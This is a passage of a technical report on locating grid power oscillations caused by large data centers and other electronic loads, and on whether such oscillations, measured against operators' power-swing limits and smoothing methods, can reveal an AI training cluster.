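Next, the engineers calculated mode shapes for the real power on the area's lines at 0.4 Hz and its second and third harmonics. Two feeds, Load 1 and Load 2, supplied the data center from substation H. The oscillation was strong in Load 2 but absent from Load 1, although the two normally shared the demand equally. Records of their currents showed that this was because demand had moved temporarily from Load 1 to Load 2 during July.

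The mode shapes could not show whether Load 2 was the source, because the line from C to S, which carried power toward the data center, swung about as much as Load 2 did. There was only one supply path, so any swing in the load had to pass along every line between the load and substation D.

To find the source, the engineers calculated cross-spectra between power and voltage. They treated power as the cause and voltage as the effect, because a load behind power electronics controls the current it draws. They relied mainly on voltage magnitude, because clock errors in the recorders can distort the voltage angle. They took a large cross-spectrum with a positive acute angle to indicate the source, and Load 2 met this test at both 0.4 and 0.8 Hz.

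### Why the outage looked like the cause

The cross-spectra depend on the assumption that power drives voltage, but a full day of data provided separate evidence. Spectrograms, which plot a signal's spectrum over time, showed similar peaks on the C–D line before the outage. At Load 2, the cycle did not change when the line at P went out.

The outage had moved the area's whole supply onto one line. For example, if the two paths had each carried half of a 12 MW swing, the swing on C–D would have risen from 6 to 12 MW without any change at the data center. By coincidence, a change inside the data center had also weakened the cycle just before the outage, so anyone comparing only the minutes before and after would have seen steady flow on the line begin to swing.

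According to Mishra and colleagues, a standard RMS-energy detector would probably have made the same mistake and classified the event as instability, because the energy between 0 and 8 Hz on the line rose sharply after the outage.

The engineers then checked whether the swings had affected the nearest 230 kV power plant, a 700 MW site with four identical turbines. They used proper orthogonal decomposition, a method that finds patterns shared by several signals without assuming that the patterns are sine waves. This suited a load whose cycle was neither smooth nor perfectly regular. The method writes each signal as

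*x*ₘ(*t*) = Σᵢ *U*ₘᵢ·*V*ᵢ(*t*),

where *V*ᵢ(*t*) is the *i*th pattern and *U*ₘᵢ is how strongly signal *m* follows it. The strongest pattern matched the power of Load 2, and the four turbines barely followed it.

The layout of the grid at substation D explains why. The C–D line carried most of the swing, but at D the swing divided among two large transformers and three other 230 kV lines, so only a small part of the 10–15 MW went in any one direction.

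This finding covers only the nearest generators. The paper does not look for a resonant response elsewhere in the Eastern Interconnection.

### A year of changing cycles

To find out whether the July cycle was typical, the engineers examined data going back to June 2024, when Load 2 began operating. A year of data at 30 readings a second contains almost a billion readings per signal, too many to process easily, so they used lower-resolution copies from Dominion's database. These copies still show oscillations below 1 Hz.

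The data center cycled at three main frequencies. From mid-June to early September 2024, the fundamental was 0.7 Hz, a cycle of about 1.4 seconds, and it did not recur after that. The most common fundamental over the year was 0.2 Hz, a five-second cycle. The 0.4 Hz cycle appeared only after almost a year of operation. Each pattern lasted at least several days before another replaced it.

Even the 0.2 Hz cycle was inconsistent. Its spectral peaks drifted continuously in December 2024 but stayed still in 2025. Mishra and colleagues say the two periods may have had different causes. They conclude that this load had no single normal pattern an operator could use as a baseline.

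The 0.2 Hz cycle may matter more to the wider grid than the 0.4 Hz one, because it lies within the 0.16–0.22 Hz range of the Eastern grid's Northeast–South mode. The published check on generators used only data from the outage, when the load was cycling at 0.4 Hz, so it did not show how generators respond to the 0.2 Hz cycle, which is the data center's most common.

The paper does not establish what the computers were doing. Training jobs with iterations of 1.4, 2.5 and 5 seconds would match the recorded oscillations, but so would other software or equipment that cycles at those rates. A change of training job could explain why one frequency replaced another. The swing was only 10–15% of the site's rated power, while researchers typically assume that a tightly synchronized training job swings by 30–90% of its chips' full power. If the site was training a model, perhaps only some of its chips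 were involved, or other equipment was smoothing the load.

Dominion could ask the customer, but Mishra and colleagues say such conversations are not practical across many data centers. They see measurements as a more efficient way to learn and a source of concrete data for later discussions.

The case shows that a utility can trace a 0.4 Hz load cycle to one feed of one data center, using methods that engineers developed for other sources of oscillation. This search was much easier than one across a whole interconnection because the area contained only a few substations, the swing was obvious on the supply line, and a recorder was already in the right place.

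### Dominion's 14.7 Hz oscillation

The earlier instability that had influenced Dominion's operators was a much faster oscillation. Staff at three substations reported flickering, and phasor data showed the voltage oscillating at about 14.7 Hz in an area with many data centers. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-center power systems, dates the event to June 2022.

*Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (2025), by Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues, reconstructs the event. The oscillation began after four generating units shut down at a nearby hydroelectric plant, which had helped keep the local grid strong. It lasted about two hours, during which Dominion's operators could do little. It stopped soon after a change in the setting of a STATCOM, a device that controls voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power.

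The phasor data came at 30 readings a second, so an oscillation at 15.3 Hz would have looked the same as one at 14.7 Hz. A fault recorder at D3, one of the data-center substations, had triggered as the oscillation began and saved six minutes of waveform samples, which normally nobody would have kept. These confirmed that the frequency was 14.7 Hz.

Mode shapes then narrowed the search. The oscillation was strongest in reactive power, and most of it flowed outward from the cluster of data centers. Substation D2, in the middle of the cluster, had no recorder, but the oscillation entering it on one side was almost the same as the oscillation leaving it on the other. This pointed to the substations on either side, D1 and D3. Two solar plants in the area were unlikely sources because the event happened at night, when they could not supply reactive power.

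Another disturbance helped engineers work out how the oscillation started. The voltage in the area dipped once a second, and the dips grew larger for about ten seconds of every minute. Each large dip made the voltage ring at 10 to 11 Hz, so the engineers could measure the damping of the ringing repeatedly without waiting for a random disturbance.

They searched the archive for similar events with a simple score:

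*d* = log(highest power between 13 and 15 Hz) − log(median power between 5 and 15 Hz).

A fault raises the power at all these frequencies, so the score stays fairly low. An oscillation near 14.7 Hz raises only the first term. In the seven events that the engineers examined closely, the damping of the 10–11 Hz response fell almost to zero, and the oscillation then jumped to about 14 or 15 Hz.

The 14.7 Hz oscillation was large as soon as it appeared, even when grid conditions were changing gradually. Mishra and colleagues think a controller had become unstable and was hitting its built-in limits, which stopped the oscillation from growing further. The data center's owner confirmed that the oscillation came from the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery systems that protect the computers during outages.

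That confirmation makes the cause more certain than in the 0.4 Hz case and rules out the computing work as the direct source. The paper sometimes calls the event a forced oscillation, but it explains the 14.7 Hz swing as a limit cycle of the unstable equipment.

The cause of the one-second dips is a separate question. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the dips could strengthen once a minute because of a data center's duty cycle. *From Grid to Chip* lists a 2023 case in which data-center power electronics unintentionally cycled once a second and excited an 11 Hz mode of the grid. Short pulses that repeat every second have a harmonic at 11 Hz. The 2023 case and the dips may be the same phenomenon, but their dates differ and the review does not link them.

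### ERCOT's 23 Hz oscillation

In Texas, ERCOT had an early clue about the oscillation's location because it appeared in the power drawn by one large load. The load had grown to about 330 MW during the week before October 25, 2024. That day it dropped by about 300 MW within a single telemetry reading, with no fault on the grid beforehand. PMU data from just before the drop showed a 7.5 Hz oscillation of 25 MW peak to peak.

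A fault recorder at the same connection took 20 samples per 60 Hz cycle, or 1,200 a second. (The report by Chatterjee and colleagues mistakenly gives 120 a second.) Its waveforms showed an oscillation at about 23 Hz with a peak-to-peak size of 50 MW. The PMU, which reported 30 times a second, had shown the oscillation at a false frequency and understated its size.

The PMU's filter probably explains most of the difference between the two figures. A P-class reference filter passes about 60% of a 23 Hz oscillation, which would reduce 50 MW to 30 MW, and commercial devices can remove more. However, the figures may come from different days. *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) takes the 50 MW figure from tests on November 1, while other ERCOT accounts date it to October 25 or 28.

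In the November tests, the load's owner reduced its consumption until the oscillation stopped. ERCOT traced the problem to old firmware on some of the equipment (Meier, 2025, *Large Loads and Their Impact on the Grid*). The load had to stay below a limit until the owner updated the firmware, and the oscillation did not return afterward.

The load was a cryptocurrency mine. The agenda for ERCOT's *LFLTF Meeting* (2025) lists the incident as a "Crypto Data Center Oscillation Event". Mining normally draws fairly steady power, so the computing work is unlikely to have caused a 23 Hz cycle. Meier adds that ERCOT is concerned that AI data centers could develop similar oscillations.

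ERCOT had probably seen the problem months earlier. Yazdanpanah, in *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*, reports swings of about 40 MW in a large load's telemetry on July 24, 2024. Meier dates a swing of the same size to September, when the load was drawing more than 300 MW. Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, treat all the swings from July to October as one 23 Hz event. Slow telemetry could show that the load's power was varying, but not the frequency of the oscillation.

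### Reproducing the Texas event

The load's owner and its transmission company had not submitted a model of the equipment, so Fan and colleagues built their own. They suspected the power supplies, which convert the grid's alternating current to direct current. Each supply keeps its internal DC voltage steady by adjusting the current it draws. When it draws more current, the grid voltage at its terminals falls slightly, so it receives less power than it would at a constant voltage and draws still more current.

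This feedback loop has the gain

−*G*_DVC·*G*_sync·(*X*_g·*i*_d)².

*G*_DVC describes the response of the DC voltage controller, and *G*_sync describes the delay in keeping the current in step with the grid voltage. *X*_g is the reactance of the grid connection, and *i*_d is the current. Near the controller's resonant frequency, the delays can make each correction reinforce the previous one, and if the gain is also large enough, the oscillation sustains itself.

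The gain depends on the square of the current, so cutting the load from 320 to 240 MW reduces the gain by about 44%. In a detailed simulation built from a model of a commercial mining machine, a 320 MW load oscillated at about 23 Hz with a 50 MW swing, much as the real load had. A 240 MW load did not oscillate.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks because Fan and colleagues adjusted the controller settings to reproduce the recorded oscillation. With the original settings, their simplified model did not oscillate. The model also uses a connection reactance typical of a weak grid, but the real load was on a strong one. The work shows that this mechanism could have caused the event, and the firmware fix and the disappearance of the oscillation at lower load are consistent with it. Fan and colleagues call their explanation a reasonable speculation.

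They also warn against applying this explanation to every data center. Dominion's 14.7 Hz oscillation was strongest in voltage and reactive power, so it needs another explanation. A closer parallel is the 2017 case at Meta's data centers, where current and voltage oscillated at 49 and 71 Hz. These are sidebands 11 Hz below and above the 60 Hz wave, so the power was probably oscillating at 11 Hz. Investigators identified the DC voltage control in the server power supplies as a major contributor.

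### The missing AI training case

By early December 2026, no published investigation appeared to have traced a grid oscillation to a load whose owner confirmed that it was training AI. The evidence about confirmed AI sites comes instead from measurements of the load itself. Chatterjee and colleagues reproduce a power trace from a real AI data center that varies at several rates, and they note that American Electric Power, a large US utility, has reported similar profiles. Such traces show that AI sites can produce periodic swings in power demand.

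*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* notes that NERC's May 2026 alert lists AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to introduce forced oscillations. *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites training swings of tens of megawatts to more than 100 MW. The largest are several times the size of Dominion's 0.4 Hz swing.

The newest field example is a Texas load profile from December 2025, which Zhang and Rose list among cases where large electronic loads varied their power in ways that could strain generator shafts. They label it a "normal load profile", which suggests ordinary operation rather than a fault, but they do not identify it as AI training.

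Better records at the facilities could fill the gap. In its report on disturbances involving large loads, the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) recommends high-resolution metering of whole facilities and individual feeders. Metering alone may not be enough, though, because a study cited in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* found that nobody can confirm a real facility's signature without the owner's private data.

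### The cases compared

Power swings in this table are from peak to peak where the sources specify it.

| Case | Frequency | Size | Instruments | Cause | Source known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2017 | 49 and 71 Hz in current and voltage | Not given | Current and voltage measurements | DC voltage control in server power supplies, a major contributor | Yes, Meta's own data centers |
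| Dominion, June 2022 | 14.6–14.8 Hz | About 4% of voltage | PMU data from five substations, one triggered waveform recording | Input stage of UPS units, confirmed by the owner | No, but two of the three data-center substations had recorders |
| Case listed in *From Grid to Chip*, 2023 | 1 Hz, exciting an 11 Hz mode | Not given | Not given | Unintended cycling of data-center power electronics | Not given |
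| ERCOT, July 2024 | Not visible in telemetry, probably 23 Hz | About 40 MW | Load telemetry | Probably the same as in October | Yes, the swing was in the load's own readings |
| ERCOT, October 2024 | 23 Hz (7.5 Hz in PMU data) | 50 MW (25 MW in PMU data) | PMU and fault recorder at the load's connection | Old firmware at a cryptocurrency mine, probably affecting power-supply control | Suspected from the start because the load's power dropped suddenly |
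| Dominion, July 2025 | 0.40 Hz | 10–15 MW | Fault recorders providing phasor data at four substations, including the load's | Normal cycle of a data center, computing work unknown | No, but a recorder was already measuring the load |

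## Power smoothing and oscillation limits

Grid operators have begun to limit how much a large computing load's power may swing, and AI companies are adding software and equipment that smooth the swings. Both measures protect generators and other customers, but they also shrink the oscillation that an investigator would look for.

### Limits on power swings

NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) found the existing continental rules inadequate for these loads. Several operators have written their own rules. The third column of this table converts each rule into the largest four-second sine wave it would allow.

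| Operator | Main limit | Largest four-second cycle (MW peak to peak) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Transmission Company (ATC), upper Midwest | 25 MW peak to peak above 0.1 Hz, and repeated changes under 25 MW within five seconds | 25 | In its planning criteria of August 2025 |
| ERCOT, Texas | 10 MW peak to peak in any five seconds, from 0.1 to 55 Hz | 10 | Proposed |
| Alberta Electric System Operator | ±160 kW in the sub-synchronous band, and changes under 16 kW per 100 milliseconds | About 0.2 | In its data-center connection requirements of August 2025 |
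| PSEG Long Island, New York | 10 MW from average to peak at 0.1–5 Hz, and 3.5 MW at 5–55 Hz | About 16 | Issued February 2026 |

The ATC and Alberta figures come from Chatterjee and colleagues, who describe all four sets of limits as preliminary. Alberta may adjust its numbers after studying a particular site. Alberta's ±160 kW limit may not cover inter-area frequencies, since engineers often use "sub-synchronous" for frequencies above about 5 Hz. However, its limit on the rate of change would restrict a slow cycle even more tightly.

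ERCOT chose a 10 MW limit on load swings to protect generator shafts. *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) gives an example in which a shaft can bear a continuous torque variation of 10% of its rating, but resonance amplifies power variations tenfold. The generator's power can then vary by only 1%, or 1 MW for a 100 MW unit. ERCOT used this 1% limit to test load swings at every bus of 100 kV or more. The number of affected power stations rose sharply as the swings grew.

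That February proposal covered repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds and exempted occasional steps. The June version, in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026), added a frequency range of 0.1 to 55 Hz. Five seconds is half a cycle at 0.1 Hz, so the window captures the full swing of any sine wave in that range. A two-second dip every 22 seconds would also count, because most of its energy is in harmonics above 0.1 Hz.

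ERCOT had planned to submit a formal rule change by the end of June. In July, *Large Load Development*, from Texas RE, the state's regional reliability organization, still described the limit as a proposal. ERCOT does not appear to have filed the change by early December.

PSEG Long Island's *Performance Requirements for Large Loads Connected to the LIPA System* (2026) applies to sites of 20 MW or more. For the lower band, the utility splits ten seconds of power data into frequency bins 0.1 Hz wide and averages the results over a minute. Any two neighboring bins together may not exceed 10 MW, and all the bins together may not exceed 20 MW. (Chatterjee and colleagues say this band starts at 1 Hz, but the utility's document starts it at 0.1 Hz, so it includes the inter-area modes.)

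These limits apply to the difference between average and peak power, so a sine wave at 0.2 Hz may swing by 20 MW in total, twice ERCOT's figure. A 0.25 Hz wave falls midway between two frequency bins, and their readings add up to about 1.3 times its true amplitude, so its total swing is limited to about 16 MW. In a May presentation, PSEG Long Island described its power-variation limits as final but some other requirements as proposed.

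Ordinary ramp limits do little to restrict the rapid power swings from AI training. California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) would limit the average change over ten minutes to 20 MW per minute. A load that rises and falls by 100 MW every four seconds could comply, because the rises and falls nearly cancel over ten minutes. California ISO is still developing separate limits on slow and fast cycling, including one meant to avoid amplifying inter-area oscillations.

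### Filling the low-power phases with software

The quickest way to smooth a training cluster's power is to give its chips other work while they wait for data. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that checks each GPU's activity every millisecond. When activity drops below a set level, Firefly starts matrix multiplications whose results nobody needs. It can hold a GPU at its full rated power, so in principle it can remove the power swing completely.

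Firefly slows training by less than 5% because it repeatedly pauses to check whether the training job needs the chip again. It also occupies processor cores, and a fault in the filler program can crash the training job. Useful low-priority work would waste less energy than the filler multiplications, but saving and restoring it would delay the smoothing.

The speed of the software determines which frequencies it can smooth. The GPU's most reliable power readings arrive every 100 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a four-second iteration but too slow for a 20 Hz fluctuation, which repeats every 50 milliseconds.

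A field result suggests that the approach works on large clusters. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a similar program that can draw up to 800 W on a GPU. On a region-scale training cluster, it left the training pulses "completely mitigated". However, a pulse no longer visible on a plot of such a large load could still measure a megawatt or more, and a long periodogram might reveal it.

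### Power controls in the chips

NVIDIA builds power smoothing into its GB200 chips. An operator can set how fast a chip's power may rise or fall, a minimum power level while it is working, and how long it stays at that level after work stops. The chip's own power controller enforces these settings. It reacts quickly enough to smooth both fast and slow fluctuations, without a second program running alongside the training job.

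Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on a GB200 with an artificial workload and a floor of 65% of rated power. They then simulated a 90% floor on the power trace they had recorded from a real H100 training job, and energy use rose by 10.5%. The increase depends on how long the chips would otherwise sit near idle. For an H100 that spends 20% of each iteration at 100 W and the rest at 700 W, a 90% floor would raise energy use by about 18%.

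The power floor cannot go above 90% of the chips' rated power, and the chips can briefly exceed that rating by 10%. A job using 100 MW could still swing by 20 MW, which would exceed a 10 MW limit. But the peaks above rated power last only about 50 milliseconds, and the chips hold their average power over a second to the rated level. So the part of the swing that could excite an inter-area mode would be closer to 10 MW, compared with about 86 MW for H100s without smoothing.

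The limits in the table do not grow with the size of the site. With the same 90% floor, chips drawing 1 GW would still have a slow swing of about 100 MW, ten times ERCOT's proposed limit. A cluster of that size would need extra smoothing from software or storage.

### Batteries and capacitors

Energy storage charges while the chips draw little power and discharges while they draw a lot. It wastes only the energy lost in charging and discharging, and it can lower the site's peak demand. Choukse and colleagues favor placing it in each rack, but they only simulated its effect on their training trace. Jensen and colleagues propose a rack power supply that uses storage this way and needs no changes to the training software.

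Storage removes fast fluctuations more easily than slow ones. If it acted as a simple low-pass filter with a ten-second time constant, it would leave less than 1% of a 2 Hz fluctuation, 6% of a 0.25 Hz fluctuation and a third of a 22-second cycle. It would also remove some of the best evidence that an oscillation is forced, because it would weaken the harmonics more than the fundamental. In a four-second square wave, the third harmonic would fall from a third of the fundamental to about a ninth.

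Smoothing a 100 MW square wave with a four-second cycle takes little storage capacity. The storage absorbs 50 MW for two seconds, about 28 kWh, and then returns it. Starting the same load under a ramp limit of 20 MW per minute would take about 4.2 MWh, or 150 times as much, because the storage would have to cover the shortfall for five minutes. Choukse and colleagues therefore propose using chip controls for starts and stops and storage for the repeating cycle.

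Supercapacitors tolerate very frequent charging but cannot supply power for minutes, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). Batteries hold more energy, but *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) warns that repeated cycling can wear them out faster and that smoothing uses capacity also needed for backup power.

A large battery serving the whole site must also respond quickly. If it responds τ seconds late, then even with perfect measurements it leaves a fraction 2·sin(π*f*τ) of a swing at frequency f. A 50-millisecond delay leaves 8% of a 0.25 Hz swing and 62% of a 2 Hz swing. At that delay, the battery makes swings above about 3.3 Hz larger. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) still describes control for high-performance smoothing as an open problem.

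Sites that run several jobs have a cheaper option that needs no new storage. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their power swings partly cancel. This cannot smooth a single large job, and jobs with slightly different iteration lengths would drift back into step. Meters on separate feeders might still record each job's full swing.

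### What a 90% cut leaves

Cutting a 100 MW swing by 90% leaves a 10 MW swing. This is at the lower end of the 10–15 MW swings that Dominion traced to one data-center feed using existing recorders. A recorder at the site's own connection should still show the cycle clearly.

The remaining signal is much harder to detect from far away. If it is a square wave with a four-second cycle, its fundamental swings by 12.7 MW. Under the conditions of the 2019 Florida event, power flows in New England would swing by about 3.2 MW instead of 32 MW. ESAMS, which reports oscillations of 2 MW or more in the Eastern Interconnection, might still list this swing. But its amplitude of 1.6 MW is less than half of what would trigger an RMS alarm in the earlier example with 10 MW of background noise.

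A periodogram could find that signal in about a minute if the noise were spread evenly up to 15 Hz, or in about 20 minutes if all the noise were below 1 Hz. Both estimates assume a perfectly regular cycle.

The loss of signal is far more serious when iterations are uneven. Suppose an unsteady cycle originally produced a peak at three times the noise level in one-minute periodograms. A 90% cut in amplitude is a 99% cut in power, so the peak would now rise only 2% above the noise. Averaging an hour of data leaves random variation of about 13%, which would hide the peak. An analyst would need roughly six weeks of data to raise the peak five standard deviations above the noise, and the grid's normal spectrum would probably change by more than 2% in that time.

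Resonance could still make a smoothed cluster's power swings detectable. If it amplified the remaining 12.7 MW swing tenfold, as in the 2005 Alberta event, power on distant lines would swing by 127 MW. A site can therefore comply with a limit designed to protect nearby generator shafts and still drive a large inter-area oscillation if its location and the frequency of its power swings favor resonance.

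Alberta's current limits would make a site much harder to detect. A four-second cycle would have an amplitude of only 0.1 MW at the site and about 0.025 MW on distant lines under Florida-like conditions. Even if the noise were evenly spread, a periodogram would need more than five days of perfectly regular cycling to detect the cycle.

### Smaller oscillations, closer metering

To enforce these limits, operators need better measurements at the sites whose oscillations they are trying to reduce. *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) notes that PMUs may have to report more than 30 times a second and that fault recorders may need extra triggers. ERCOT was discussing these improvements with transmission companies in April.

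PSEG Long Island also requires a site's owner to disclose in advance any process that makes demand cycle by more than 5% of the site's rated maximum within ten minutes, including the size, frequency range, shape and persistence of the swings. At a 100 MW site, this covers swings well below the utility's limits. The owner must give 60 days' notice of any change that could affect compliance, including changes to computing algorithms. The site must also have a protective relay that continuously monitors its power variation, and recorders for analyzing disturbances.

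With the limits in place, the utility that connects a training cluster could therefore know more about the cluster's power cycle, even though the cycle is smaller. Neighboring operators and outside researchers see the smaller signal but don't have the site records. Even the utility may keep little evidence if it relies on triggered recordings.

A computing job spread over several sites could stay within the limit at each site and still produce a large combined swing. Ten sites that each swing by 10 MW in step produce a 100 MW swing. Zhang and Rose acknowledge this possibility and say that ERCOT would need to develop a remedy if it found such a case. PSEG Long Island already applies its limits to the combined demand of synchronized sites, but to enforce them it has to establish that the sites are synchronized, for example by comparing their records.

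Some large power swings will remain. California's working group has not decided whether its rules would apply to existing customers. PSEG Long Island may allow larger swings where a detailed study shows that the risk is low. Those exceptions would tend to go to sites where a swing has little effect on the rest of the grid, and distant instruments are least likely to detect swings at those sites.

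## Whether a located load can be identified as a training cluster

Tracing an oscillation to a data center locates its source but does not establish its cause. To identify AI training as the cause, an investigator has to rule out alternatives, such as faulty equipment or other kinds of computing, and estimate how common those alternatives are.

### What a location identifies

How precisely a source can be located depends on where the instruments are. The location may be a region with hundreds of large customers, a substation, or a single feed, as in Dominion's 0.4 Hz case. Even a single feed may serve several tenants, because a data center's owner may rent space to many companies. A cloud company may also rent the same chips to different customers from week to week. The load on a feed can change too, as it did at Dominion's site, so a recorder on only one feed can miss an oscillation.

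The cycle also reveals little about the model. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second during training and 0.3 to 0.7 times a second during fine-tuning, so a 0.6 Hz cycle could come from either. The distinction matters if a rule permits fine-tuning but restricts large training runs.

### Other causes of a slow cycle

This table lists what an investigator would usually expect from each cause. The entries are tendencies, and one site can combine several of them.

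| Cause | Frequency and harmonics | Real or reactive power | Changes over weeks | When the load falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | About 0.05–1 Hz, often with strong harmonics | Mostly real | Similar frequency for days or longer, with pauses and jumps between jobs | Swing shrinks as the job uses fewer chips |
| Industrial process | Erratic in an arc furnace, very regular in a particle accelerator | Often both | Follows batches, shifts or experiments | Stops with the process |
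| Cryptocurrency mining | No slow cycle expected from the computing | Mostly real | Long flat periods, with cuts when electricity is expensive | Total power drops as machines switch off |
| Converter control fault | Often above 10 Hz, but can be slower | Either or both | Changes with grid conditions, ends after a repair | May disappear below a certain load |
| Inference | Usually irregular, though batch jobs may cycle | Mostly real | Often follows daily demand | Fluctuations shrink |
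| Scientific computing | Can resemble training | Mostly real | Changes with each simulation | Swing shrinks as the job uses fewer chips |

Industrial loads are usually the easiest to rule out, because a utility knows which of its customers are steelworks. Krajacic and colleagues note that particle accelerators, arc furnaces and smelters caused similar problems decades ago. If a furnace and a data center share a substation, reactive power can help separate them. Server racks usually have equipment that keeps their reactive power low, whereas an arc furnace draws large and erratic amounts. A particle accelerator's magnets pulse at fixed intervals, so their spectral line should be narrower than that of a training job with uneven iterations.

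Cryptocurrency mining machines have no reason to vary their power in step, because each one tests its own guesses without waiting for the others. But many mines respond to electricity prices. In NERC's *Large Loads Task Force (LLTF) Kickoff Meeting* (2024), ERCOT described some of its newer large loads, mostly mines and data centers, as extremely sensitive to price. Over 12 months, it counted 255 five-minute intervals in which large loads changed their consumption by more than the reserve ERCOT had bought to balance supply and demand. If a load repeatedly drops when prices are high, that is therefore evidence that it is a mine, although the operator of a training cluster could also agree to reduce its load.

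An engineer can test for a control fault by checking how the oscillation responds when the load or the grid changes. ERCOT's 23 Hz oscillation stopped when the mine's owner reduced consumption, and Dominion's 14.7 Hz oscillation began after nearby generators shut down. A training cycle should continue at the same frequency when only the grid changes, as Dominion's 0.4 Hz cycle did during a line outage. An unchanged frequency is evidence against a control fault that depends on the grid, but other kinds of computing would also keep the same frequency.

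The chips' own power controls can also oscillate slowly. On a single NVIDIA A100 GPU, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that appeared when the workload varied, but not when it was constant or the chip was idle. This range includes the frequency of Dominion's cycle, but the effect is probably too small to explain a swing of 10 to 15 MW. Separate chips are unlikely to oscillate in step, and 100,000 independent swings of 100 W would typically add up to about 32 kW.

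Inference usually has no steady cycle, because servers keep adding new requests and removing finished ones. Krajacic and colleagues also expect smaller swings from inference than from training, since fewer servers may work in step. But some inference does not serve live users, such as when a company evaluates a finished model on a large stored dataset. Kimpson and colleagues warn that such batch jobs may repeat training's pattern of computing and data transfer.

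Scientific computing may be the hardest alternative to rule out. A climate simulation advances in time steps, and its processors often exchange results after each one. *Minos* (2026), a study of GPU power use, compares a scientific program called LSMS with inference on a Llama language model. LSMS left the GPU nearly idle most of the time, with occasional large bursts, while inference produced power spikes throughout. If thousands of chips ran a program like LSMS in sync, the whole site's power would rise and fall with the bursts. Few scientific computers draw as much as 100 MW, however, so a load that large is less likely to be one.

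Waveform recordings may also help identify the load, because they show the faster fluctuations within each computing phase. If these fluctuations start and stop with the slow cycle, a furnace or cooling system is a less likely cause. A synchronized computing job other than training could still produce the same pattern.

### How much a detected cycle changes the probability

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of large electronic loads train AI, and that a sustained slow cycle is detectable at 60% of those loads and at 10% of the others.

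Out of 1,000 loads, 200 train AI, and 120 of these show a cycle. The other 800 include 80 that show one. An investigator who finds a cycle at a randomly chosen load should therefore raise the probability of training from 20% to 120/200, or 60%. In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds after detection = odds before × (rate in training loads / rate in other loads).

The odds begin at 1 to 4, and the detected cycle multiplies them by six.

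| Assumptions | Probability of training if a cycle is found | Probability if none is found |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 10% |
| Smoothing lowers the 60% rate to 15% | 27% | 19% |
| Only 1% of non-training loads cycle | 94% | 9% |
| Only 2% of all loads train AI | 11% | 1% |

If smoothing is common, the absence of a cycle lowers the probability that the load is a training cluster only from 20% to 19%, because most training clusters would show no cycle either.

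The rate among non-training loads matters just as much, but there seems to be no published survey of it. Further evidence can lower the effective rate by ruling out some of these loads. If tests of reactive power and load level ruled out half of the 80 non-training loads without excluding any training cluster, the probability would rise from 60% to 75%. But several tests may exclude the same alternatives and leave others in place. For example, strong harmonics, real-power swings and a cycle that continues through a grid outage all fit a synchronized scientific simulation as well as they fit training.

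### Recognizing training from power measurements

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) noted that power monitoring alone could not distinguish training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling, and that no published study had measured the false-positive rate of power-based detection. Three later studies provide some evidence, using measurements taken at increasing distances from the chip's own sensors.

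*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that identifies training from nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing and graphics work. The software correctly separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time, but it was less accurate on some unfamiliar workloads designed to disguise training.

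The software detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. Its detections are less reliable when training is uncommon. If only 20% of the monitored chips were training, about 11% of detections would be wrong. The method also needs readings from inside the machine and a way to prevent the operator from falsifying them.

An outside inspector can avoid relying on a chip's own readings by clamping a current probe around its power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp did this on one NVIDIA H200 GPU in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), recording current 10 million times a second. They collected 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their software first classified the work as AI or non-AI, then classified AI work as training or inference. It was 97% accurate on models it had not been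 trained on.

The result does not transfer to a grid meter. The probe did not register frequencies below 34 Hz, so the software could not have used a training cycle near 1 Hz. The software relied heavily on the optimizer update, the stage at which training changes the model's weights. The method still worked when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 samples a second, but Dominion's fault recorders take 4,800 a second. The recorders also measure the combined power of many chips, after power supplies and other equipment have smoothed out much of the fast detail.

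Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for the data available at a site's grid connection. They tested it on simulated traces because measurements from large sites are proprietary. It works in three steps:

1. The software divides five minutes of power readings into 16-second pieces that overlap by half. This gives 36 spectra, eight seconds apart.
2. In each spectrum, it divides the power at every frequency by the median power between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, then takes the logarithm. Call the result *L*ⱼ(*k*) for frequency step *k* in spectrum *j*.
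3. It searches for the path through the *N* spectra with the highest score,

*V* = (1/*N*)·max[Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ) − Σⱼ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|].

The second sum subtracts one unit for every 0.0625 Hz that the path moves between neighboring spectra, so a spectral line that drifts slowly scores better than random peaks at scattered frequencies.

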